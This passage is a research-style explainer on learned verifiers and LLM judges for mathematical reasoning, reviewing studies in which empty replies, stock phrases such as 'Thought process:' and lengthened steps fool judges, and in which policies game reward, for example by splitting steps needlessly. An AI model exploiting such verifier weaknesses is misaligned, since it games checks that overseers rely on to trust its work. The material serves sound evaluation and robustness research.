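# How superficial features of text mislead learned verifiers of reasoning

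## How a learned verifier turns text into a score

A learned verifier is a model that reads an answer or a piece of reasoning and judges whether it is correct. It returns a yes or no, or a number between 0 and 1. Most learned verifiers are large language models that developers have trained further for this task, and most research on them concerns mathematics, where the right answer is usually known. Unlike a fixed rule, such as a program that compares two strings, a learned verifier judges text in whatever way best reproduced the labels in its training data. It can therefore react to a text's length, layout, tone or opening words, even though none of these determines whether the reasoning is correct.

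Verifiers exist because language models write their answers partly at random. A model given the same problem eight times will write eight solutions, often with different answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this with a model of 7 billion parameters on seven benchmarks in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. On average, 74.7% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the eight, while taking the most common answer solved 66.2%. A perfect verifier would pick a correct solution whenever there was one, raising the score from 66.2% to 74.7%. Verifiers can add less where models rarely err. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), three large models solved 96.9% of a set of grade-school problems by majority vote over four samples, and 99.0% of the problems had a correct solution among the four.

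The simplest use of a score is Best-of-N, which samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. A score can also guide a search, in which the model proposes several next steps and continues from the one that scores best. Developers also use scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains the model that writes the solutions (the policy) to write more of the kind that the verifier scores highly.

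### From final answers to single steps

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues set a pattern that later work still follows in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained one model to write solutions. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions, marked each right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the marks. At test time, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once.

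Accuracy rose until the small verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, and then it fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to solutions that fool the verifier, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high score. They also noticed that a verifier could work well even if it was much smaller than the model it judged, and they suspected that it often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking thoroughly.

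Marking by final answer has a gap, since a solution can reach the right number by a wrong route. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens on GSM8K. Training a model on final answers alone and training it on human-written steps left nearly the same share of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among the right answers, however, 19.8% rested on at least one faulty step in the first case and 11.4% in the second. (The human raters disagreed a good deal, so the second pair of figures is rough.)

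Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then paid people to label single steps on a much larger scale, using MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Their step verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 candidates per problem. It beat both majority voting and a verifier that judged whole solutions, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. Cobbe and colleagues had seen their verifier decline as candidates were added, and the whole-solution verifier also became slightly worse on the easiest fifth of the problems, while the step verifier's accuracy stayed about the same.

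### Answer checkers and step verifiers

An answer checker has the easier task because its input includes the right answer. It takes a question q, a reference answer a* and a response o, and returns a verdict of YES or NO. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}. In reinforcement learning, the policy receives a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

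A short program can make the same comparison, and many projects rely on one, but it can reject a correct answer written in a different form from the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a program fails to match if it lacks the right conversion rule. The paper tested three widely used programs. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one difficult problem set. Small settings also affect which answers are accepted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

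A learned answer checker recognises more of these variants, at the risk of accepting responses that no program would accept. Huang and colleagues run the program first and have the model judge only the answers the program rejects. This combination accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still right.

A step verifier, usually called a process reward model (PRM), scores each step of a chain of reasoning without a reference answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) writes the score of step i as r_i = PRM(q, s_1, …, s_i), where q is the question and s_1, …, s_i are the steps up to and including step i. The wording of step 2 can therefore, in principle, shift the score of step 9. Most step verifiers judge mathematics, but *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026)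 describes one that judges reasoning about software tests and matched human-verified labels on 77% of steps.

Programs can replace learned verifiers only where the reasoning steps have a formal structure. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes this approach and derives its checks from the declared type signature of each operation. It objects that learned step verifiers bring back the "gameability and opacity" that fixed rules had removed from the grading of final answers. The objection is fair, but a program cannot type-check algebra written in English sentences, and a learned verifier is often the only automatic way to check reasoning in ordinary prose.

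### Scores from a classifier and scores from a sentence

A language model's last layer normally assigns a number to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the model converts these numbers into probabilities. A discriminative verifier uses a language model to produce a single number instead. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues replaced the last layer with a small one that outputs one value at the end of each step. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token and used its number as the score. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the raw value z to a number between 0 and 1.

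Training then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, commonly −log r for a correct solution with score r and −log(1 − r) for an incorrect one. If an incorrect solution scores 0.9, the penalty is 2.3, and if it scores 0.1, the penalty is about 0.1. The penalty depends only on the score and the label. If long solutions in the training data are mostly correct, the model can therefore reduce the penalty by relying on length, just as it could by checking the reasoning.

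A generative verifier keeps the ordinary last layer and gives its verdict as text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a solution and take the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. The model can also write a check of the solution before it answers. Because a single check may contain a mistake, they sample 32 and average the resulting probabilities.

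In one of their examples, Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He subscribes to Netflix for 10 dollars, and to Hulu and Disney Plus for 10 dollars each, with 20% off for the pair. The solution being scored applies the price of 10 dollars to the pair rather than to each service, so it prices the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16 and concludes that Tim saves 42 dollars instead of 34. The discriminative verifier gave this fluent, neatly ordered solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier recomputed the price of the pair, found the error, and gave the solution 0.0015. Over the whole GSM8K test, using the generative verifier to choose among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of solved problems from 73% to 93.4%.

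That example is a favourable one. On a harder problem, where the solution botched an algebraic simplification, the same two verifiers gave 0.827 and 0.438, and 0.438 is close to undecided. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that generative verifiers have often lagged behind discriminative ones on benchmarks, because writing a critique is harder than classifying. A verifier can also write out a check without actually performing it. In a transcript from *Verification Beats Voting*, the problem says that Sara is paid for mowing the lawn only after her first four times. The checker quoted that condition word for word, marked a solution that paid her for every mowing as matching it, and judged the solution sound.

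### Where the labels come from

A verifier learns from examples that people or programs have already labeled. Checking the final answer is an easy way to label a whole solution. Individual steps are harder to label, and different sources of step labels measure different things.

Human annotators are the most direct source of step labels. Lightman and colleagues had annotators label each step of a solution, up to and including the first error, as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but did not advance the solution. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Because labelling was expensive, the researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier, so each of these contained a mistake the verifier had missed. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that labelling errors affect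 about a fifth of PRM800K.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps without human annotators. From a given step, they had a model finish the solution several times and counted how often it reached the known answer. If three of eight continuations succeed, the step's "soft" label is 3/8 and its "hard" label is 1, because at least one succeeded. When checked against 160 steps that they labelled by hand, the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. This may be because extra continuations give the model more chances to reach the right answer from a faulty step, which then gets labelled as good. If each continuation from a faulty step has a one in ten chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one does so is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight.

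A larger model can also judge each step, and the smaller verifier learns to imitate its verdicts. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a step verifier for models that search for documents before they answer, a human audit of 50 solutions agreed with the larger model on 84% of the steps. A second audit, by a frontier model, measured agreement for each type of step using kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer and 0.12 on steps of pure reasoning. The reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit, and the researchers attribute the low figure to how subjective it is to call a thought useful. Formal tools avoid that problem for the steps they can check. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses the logic solver Z3 to check each step of a deduction automatically.

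Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained otherwise similar step verifiers on labels from different sources and compared them using Best-of-8 over the seven benchmarks and ProcessBench. In ProcessBench, a verifier must find the first faulty step in a solution or confirm that there is none. It gets a high F1 score only if it does well on both faulty and sound solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Problems solved, Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
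|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Verdicts of a larger model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels produced the best error detector from the least data, but that verifier came behind two of the others in Best-of-8. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so it favors a verifier that gives high scores to solutions with bad steps but correct results. Training on labels from continuations encourages such scoring, because these labels record whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. All four verifiers fell short of the 66.2% that a plain majority vote achieved. The researchers did better by keeping only the examples on which continuations and a larger model agreed about where the error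 was. Their final 7-billion-parameter verifier solved 67.6% and reached an F1 of 73.5.

### From many step scores to one

A step verifier scores each step of a solution, so ranking whole solutions requires combining those scores into one number. The combining rule determines whether a low score on one step affects the ranking. Suppose a solution's four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85, which suggests an error in the third step. The last score is 0.85, the minimum is 0.20, the product is about 0.15 and the average is about 0.73. A second solution scores 0.80 on all four steps. The first solution ranks higher if the rule uses the last score, but lower if it uses the minimum, the product or the average, though the difference in averages is small.

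Each rule has its own bias. The product treats the scores as probabilities and estimates the chance that every step is correct, so it falls as steps accumulate. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged a slight bias against solutions with many steps but chose the product because it solved 78.2% of their problems, against 77.6% for the minimum. The average, which *FunPRM* (2026) describes as the typical choice for Best-of-N, can favor solutions with more steps. Adding six trivial steps at 0.99 to the flawed solution above raises its average from 0.73 to 0.88, even though the error remains. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that a policy whose reward included the average step score learned to break simple operations into needless sub-steps.

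For some verifiers, the last step's score is the right one to use for the whole solution. When the labels come from sampled continuations, each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The final estimate already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the estimates would count the same doubt many times. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for such verifiers, while the product and the minimum suited those with labels from people or from a larger model. They also found that in four openly available step verifiers, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so the answer often settles the ranking even though these verifiers score every step.

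### False positives and false negatives

A verifier's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses or steps that it accepts, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct ones that it rejects. If 40 of 100 responses are correct, and a verifier accepts 36 of those along with 12 of the 60 wrong ones, its FNR is 4/40, or 10%, and its FPR is 12/60, or 20%. A quarter of the responses it accepts are wrong. On harder problems, where only 10 of 100 responses are correct, a verifier with the same rates accepts 9 correct responses and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of the responses it accepts are wrong.

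Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct responses, and models by accepting wrong ones. In a comparison on 500 MATH problems from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker accepted 0% of wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. One trained mathematics verifier in the survey was an exception, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

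For a verifier that returns a number, both rates depend on the cutoff for acceptance, and moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When Lightman and colleagues used their large verifier to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as wrong if the verifier gave it more than a 20% probability of being wrong, because the verifier was slightly biased towards approval. The rates also depend on what "correct" means. If a verifier accepts a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step, that is a true positive when only the answer is judged, but a false positive when the reasoning is judged too.

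### Two tests for a superficial cue

An error rate shows how often a verifier makes mistakes, but not why. To test whether a verifier responds to superficial features of a text, researchers edit the text and see how the score changes. Tiwari and colleagues define ΔR as the score of the edited solution minus the score of the original. They require ΔR to be close to zero when an edit changes only the wording, and strongly negative when it breaks the logic.

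A correct solution to Tim's problem might contain the step "Hulu and Disney Plus together cost 20 dollars, less 20%, which is 16 dollars." Rewriting it as "with a fifth off, the pair comes to 16 dollars" should not change the score. Changing 20 dollars to 10 and 16 to 8 should lower the score sharply, however smoothly the sentence still reads. A superficial cue is any feature of the text that can change without affecting whether the reasoning is valid. A verifier has learned a shortcut when its score depends on such a cue because the cue was correlated with correctness in its training data.

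Neither test is enough alone. A verifier that gave every text 0.7 would pass the first one. The edits also need checking, since a longer version of a step often adds new information. Tiwari and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write their edits and validated that the edits preserved the meaning. The choice of solutions to edit matters too. A correct solution that already scores 0.99 can hardly score higher, so a cue that inflates scores will show up mainly on wrong solutions. Even a small shift can do harm, because Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and when two candidates score close together, a gain of 0.02 can put the wrong one first.

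## Answer checkers that accept empty replies and stock opening phrases

Replies that contain no reasoning are a simple test of whether a verifier reacts to superficial features. Zhao and colleagues gave twelve answer checkers ten replies that contained no answer, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. They call these replies "master keys". Each checker had the correct answer in its prompt, but Meta's LLaMA3-70B still accepted 80.6% of the replies, and OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

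The group discovered the problem when one of its training runs collapsed and the policy wrote little except stock opening phrases. Earlier studies had found that the order of two responses, or a stock phrase placed between them, affects which one a judge prefers. Comparing a reply with a known answer looks much safer, because the judge does not have to form an opinion about quality.

### Ten replies with no answer in them

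Four of the ten replies are a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three are English phrases: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution". The other three are the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". Zhao and colleagues paired each reply with every question in five test sets. Three sets are mathematical: GSM8K, MATH, and 933 problems from AIME, a difficult US school competition. The other two are Multi-subject RLVR, with 6,000 questions from a range of disciplines, and NaturalReasoning, with 5,000 open-ended questions. Each judge therefore gave more than 180,000 verdicts. Since every reply is wrong, the share of YES verdicts is the false positive rate.

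In the paper's example, Ali has 21 dollars and Leila gives him half of her 100 dollars, so the reference answer is 71. One response is 21+100−(100−100/2), which equals 71 but doesn't state the number. Learned checkers are meant to recognise such matches. Another response is the single word "Solution".

The judge's prompt contains the question, the response under the label "Solution Process", and the reference answer. The judge must compare only the final answers and reply with one word, YES if they match in meaning and NO if they do not or if the solution is "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". A response that consists only of the word "Solution" gives no final answer, so the correct verdict is NO. On GSM8K, however, GPT-4o answered YES to this response 40.1% of the time, and Alibaba's large open model Qwen2.5-72B did so 90.5% of the time.

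The table compares these error rates with two measures of how well the judges handle ordinary responses. For the first, five of the researchers graded 500 responses and took the majority verdict. They could use search engines but not language models. The second is accuracy on VerifyBench, a public benchmark for answer checkers. The average FPR weights the five test sets equally.

| Judge | Average FPR (%) | Highest FPR for one reply on one test set (%) | Agreement with human graders (kappa) | VerifyBench accuracy (%) |
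|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 0.73 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 | 94.2 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | 0.81 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 89.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | – | 95.0 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 0.70 | 67.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | – | 95.7 |
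| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 95.0 |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM had already been trained by their developers to check answers, and each ran with its own prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained two other judges to reject replies that were empty or contained only a stock opening phrase, and these judges accepted fewer than 1% of such replies on average.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of whether it will accept content-free replies. Qwen2.5-72B agrees with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o does and scores about the same on VerifyBench, but it accepts more than four times as many content-free replies. This is probably because ordinary responses nearly always contain an answer. If one response in a hundred had none, a judge that accepted all of those would lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

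Averages can also hide a severe weakness. General-Verifier accepted 9.7% of the replies overall, but on AIME it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. GPT-4o and o1 most often accepted the sentence about solving the problem step by step, on 53.6% and 37.3% of GSM8K problems respectively. Claude 4 Sonnet most often accepted a blank space, on 57.7% of MATH problems. A filter that discards replies without any letters would remove the blank space but not the step-by-step sentence. A list of banned replies would not be enough either, because searches have found many other phrases that verifiers wrongly accept.

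Small changes to an empty reply can greatly change how often a checker accepts it. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a colon 24.4% of the time and a comma 0.3% of the time. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the English word "Solution" 90.9% of the time and its Chinese equivalent 88.2%, but the Spanish word only 27.7% and the Japanese 12.9%. All four words mean the same thing and none of them answers the question, so the verdicts must depend on the particular characters.

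### Why a larger judge can do worse

Zhao and colleagues tested all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters and rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion. It was low again at 7 and 14 billion, then climbed at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's low rate has no practical value because its verdicts on ordinary responses barely agree with those of human graders (a kappa of 0.10).

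The researchers guess that the smallest model matches strings and rejects whatever looks different from the reference. Models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters may detect loose similarities, such as a shared unit or symbol, without being able to check them, and so output YES too often. This explanation is hard to apply to a reply of just a colon, which shares no unit or symbol with most reference answers. The researchers suggest that the comparison becomes precise at 7 and 14 billion parameters.

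The researchers hypothesise that the largest judges may solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own result instead of with the response. In Ali's case, the judge would work out 71, see that the reference is 71, and output YES whatever the response was. They got the idea from Claude 4 Sonnet, which sometimes ignored the instruction to compare and worked out the answer independently. However, they rarely saw other models do this, and Claude's FPR is far below that of Qwen2.5-72B, whose behaviour the hypothesis is meant to explain.

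Deleting the question from the prompt is a more direct test, because the judge then has nothing to solve. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the average FPR over the ten replies and the results for a prompt that asks for written reasoning.

| Test set | 72B, standard prompt (%) | 72B, no question (%) | 72B, reasoning and voting (%) | 7B, standard prompt (%) | 7B, no question (%) | 7B, reasoning and voting (%) |
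|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 51.6 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 34.6 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 23.9 |

On GSM8K the larger model's FPR fell from 87.6% to 0.0%, so nearly all of its false acceptances on the mathematical sets depended on seeing the question. This fits the hypothesis's prediction, but it does not show that the judge solved the questions. A judge that merely found 71 a plausible answer to a question about 21 and 100 dollars would behave the same way. Using a false reference answer would help distinguish these possibilities. If the reference were 61, a judge that had worked out 71 would output NO to "Solution", while a judge checking only whether the reference was plausible might still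 output YES.

Other results do not fit the hypothesis. On NaturalReasoning, the larger model's FPR fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so four fifths of its false acceptances remained when there was no problem to solve. Long reference answers do not seem to explain this, because Multi-subject RLVR also has many of them and the rate there fell to 4.9%. The wording of the reply also matters more than it should, since a judge that ignored the response would treat all ten replies alike. Qwen2.5-72B came fairly close to that on GSM8K, with acceptance rates between 77% and 91%, but its rates on AIME ranged from 13% to 91%.

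Self-solving is an even less likely explanation for some of the smaller judges. LLaMA3-8B accepted 79.1% of the replies on GSM8K and 82.0% on AIME, although the AIME problems are far harder and a model of that size should solve few of them. General-Verifier has only 1.5 billion parameters, and its own prompt includes the instruction "Do not solve the question by yourself", yet it accepted "Thought process:" on most AIME problems. At least one other mechanism must be at work. One candidate is the layout of the standard prompt, which puts the reference answer right after the response. A judge might treat the reference as the missing end of a reply such as "Thought process:", but this would need its own test.

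Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out when the task is mathematical. But whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. For instance, 0.5π and 90° match only if the question asks for an angle. In open-ended subjects, a judge often cannot interpret the reference answer without the question.

### Written reasoning and majority votes

A judge limited to one word can't write out its reasoning, so letting it reason first seems natural. The generative verifiers in the previous section improved when they wrote out a check and the researchers averaged many verdicts, but they had no reference answer. Zhao and colleagues tried a similar method with judges that had one. They told four judges to explain the comparison step by step before giving a verdict, drew five samples for each reply, and took the majority verdict.

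The results differed widely between judges. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The worst change was on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B went from 12.8% to 87.6%. LLaMA3-8B improved on MATH, from 85.6% to 42.5%, and on AIME, from 82.0% to about 8%, but hardly changed on GSM8K. LLaMA3-70B improved on four of the test sets and got worse on GSM8K, where it ended at 96.7%.

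The self-solving hypothesis fits these figures better than it fits the results of the standard prompt. With written reasoning, each of the four judges accepted the most replies on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, fewer on MATH, and the fewest on AIME, the hardest. The wording of the reply also stopped mattering on GSM8K, where LLaMA3-70B's acceptance rates across the ten replies ranged from 63% to 89% with the standard prompt but only from 96% to 97% with written reasoning. One would expect this if the judge solves the problem, finds that the reference is right, and reports a match.

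It would also explain the jump in Qwen2.5-7B, which probably cannot solve a grade-school problem when it outputs only one word but can when it writes out its reasoning first. LLaMA3-8B's original rate of false acceptances on AIME must have had another cause, perhaps a tendency to output YES when there is no answer to compare, and writing out the comparison seems to have corrected most of it. Reasoning may therefore remove one source of false acceptances and add another, with the balance depending on the judge and the difficulty of the problems.

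Voting removes only the errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a judge outputs YES for "Solution" with probability 0.3, the majority of five independent samples is YES 16% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, the majority is YES 68% of the time, so voting makes the judge worse. Zhao and colleagues changed the prompt, the number of samples and the sampling temperature at once, so the separate effects are unknown. At the low temperature they used, five samples tend to be alike, so most of the change probably came from the reasoning.

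Votes from different judges help only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often language-model judges make the same errors. In its main group of ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. By the usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), their ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Among highly accurate frontier judges, the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The pattern held across companies, so using judges from several providers does not reliably solve the problem. Mixing frontier judges with open ones worked best.

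A more elaborate method estimates the biases that judges share and corrects for them. *CARE* (2026) combines 11 to 20 judges, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in a statistical model that separates the quality of a response from features that affect many judges at once, such as length and style. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method neutralised two of the master keys. They also cite another study in which combining judges closed at most 11% of the gap to fully independent voting.

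### Thirteen kinds of worthless answer

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of patterns on 16 verifiers. They wrote 13 kinds of answer, none of which attempts the problem. For each of 471 mathematics problems, they drew one answer of each kind at random, for a total of 6,123 answers per verifier.

Two of the kinds, single symbols (such as an opening brace) and strings of 1,000 random characters, have no content at all. Several others only assert success, with the word "Correct", the same word repeated twenty times, or a claim to have checked the answer step by step. Some answers imitate a system message or the verdict the verifier is about to give, and others hide such text in web code, mathematical notation or unusual characters. The table gives the share of answers that nine of the verifiers accepted.

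| Verifier | Single symbols (%) | Random characters (%) | Claim to have checked (%) | Average of all 13 kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 | 77.9 | 23.7 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
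| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Models specialised in mathematics were much easier to fool than general models of the same size. Training a model to verify answers did not reliably protect it. Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on examples of correct verification. Among ordinary answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the fine-tuned model identified 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But its average acceptance rate for worthless answers also rose, from 12.3% to 18.8%. Part of that rise may come from the prompt, because the researchers showed the question to their trained verifier but not to the untrained models.

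The same difference in prompts probably explains an apparent conflict between the two papers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the replies in Zhao and colleagues' test but only 0.4% of single symbols in Huang and colleagues' test. Huang and colleagues gave untrained judges a prompt that left out the question and told them to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, the same model's FPR on the three mathematical sets also fell below 3%. This kind of error rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a figure for Qwen2.5-72B means little without the prompt used.

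The effect of model size also changes. The averages for the general Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters are 6.2%, 3.7%, 2.2%, 2.6% and 1.2%. The steep rise that Zhao and colleagues saw at the largest sizes is absent, which supports their view that the question causes most false acceptances by large judges. But a large model can still be vulnerable to a particular pattern. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of the answers that claimed to have been checked, while the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted none.

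Two transcripts of R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B show that a verifier can accept meaningless answers even when it writes out its reasoning. In one, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy's whole answer was an opening brace. The verifier took the number from the reference answer and read the brace as the set {0.3}. It then argued that a set with one element is equivalent to that element, and accepted the answer. In the other transcript, the answer was a long run of random characters. The verifier's reasoning copied the string and stopped, but the verifier still judged the two answers mathematically equivalent.

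### Why discriminative verifiers resisted

The two xVerify models are discriminative verifiers, and neither accepted more than 1.1% of any kind of answer. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the absence of intermediate text. A generative verifier writes text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that text, as in the transcript with the brace.

This can be only part of the explanation, because the failure also occurs without intermediate text. The general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' standard test wrote only YES or NO, and three of them accepted most of the empty replies. Written reasoning also does not always make the failure worse. It greatly reduced the false positive rate of LLaMA3-8B on the harder mathematics.

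Huang and colleagues also suggest that learning to sort answers into two classes teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant features of the text. A generative verifier must model a much larger range of outputs and may pick up more accidental associations. Multi-sub RM gives this idea some support. It was trained to output a single YES or NO, using Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on ordinary responses as labels. It accepted 1.1% of the empty replies, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%.

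But training on two-class labels does not by itself make a verifier ignore superficial features, since a classifier can learn a stock phrase as a shortcut just as it can learn length. The training data of xVerify and Multi-sub RM may matter as much as the form of their output. The evidence for discriminative verifiers in these tests also comes from just two models of one family, whose training data differs from that of the other verifiers. A fair comparison would train the same base model on the same examples twice, once as a classifier and once as a generative verifier.

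Even if the advantage is real, it applies only to answers with no content. A verifier that always rejects a lone colon can still accept a fluent but wrong answer. The discriminative verifier, for example, gave a score of 0.999 to the wrong calculation of Tim's savings.

### Newer judges

The judges in both papers date from 2024 and 2025. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers studies published up to September 2026, but it still takes its rates for empty replies from Zhao and colleagues. It is still unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 would judge a reply that contains only a colon. In tests on other tasks, false acceptances remain the main kind of error in newer judges.

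In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges that included Gemini and Claude Opus models assessed solutions proposed by another model. In 14 of the 20 conditions, at least 70% of the judges' errors were false acceptances. The strong judges' false rejection rate stayed below 5% whenever they had a transcript of the participants' arguments. The solutions were real attempts, so these results show which way the judges erred, not how they respond to empty text.

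Models that judge computer use can lack the evidence they need, which makes their situation closer to judging an empty reply. *OSReward* (2026) studied models that decide from screenshots whether another model has completed a task on a computer. Across eight judges on the benchmark OSWorld, 88% of the errors were false acceptances. The false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% once a run went past 16 steps. The paper attributes this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which cannot confirm that a long task is complete. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting increased its accuracy only slightly, from 89.0% to 90.4%.

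*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that work with both images and text. It measured how well each judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones separately from how readily it accepts an answer. Plausible explanations made every judge readier to accept answers except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. The shift was much smaller in GPT-5.4 than in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. Some recent judges thus resist a persuasive explanation, though an explanation gives them content to evaluate, unlike a reply containing only a colon.

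## Length: when a longer step scores higher

Length can affect a verifier's score even when a reply contains real reasoning. This effect is also easy to test, because anyone can lengthen a step without changing its meaning.

Researchers first documented the effect in preference reward models, which learn from people's choices between whole answers. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with such a model and found that scores rose strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues examined the same correlation that year in *A Long Way to Go*. Some of this effect may reflect what the raters wanted, since people may prefer a longer answer because it contains more. A step verifier, however, should judge only whether a step is valid, and saying the same thing in more words does not make it more valid.

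### Lengthening a step without changing it

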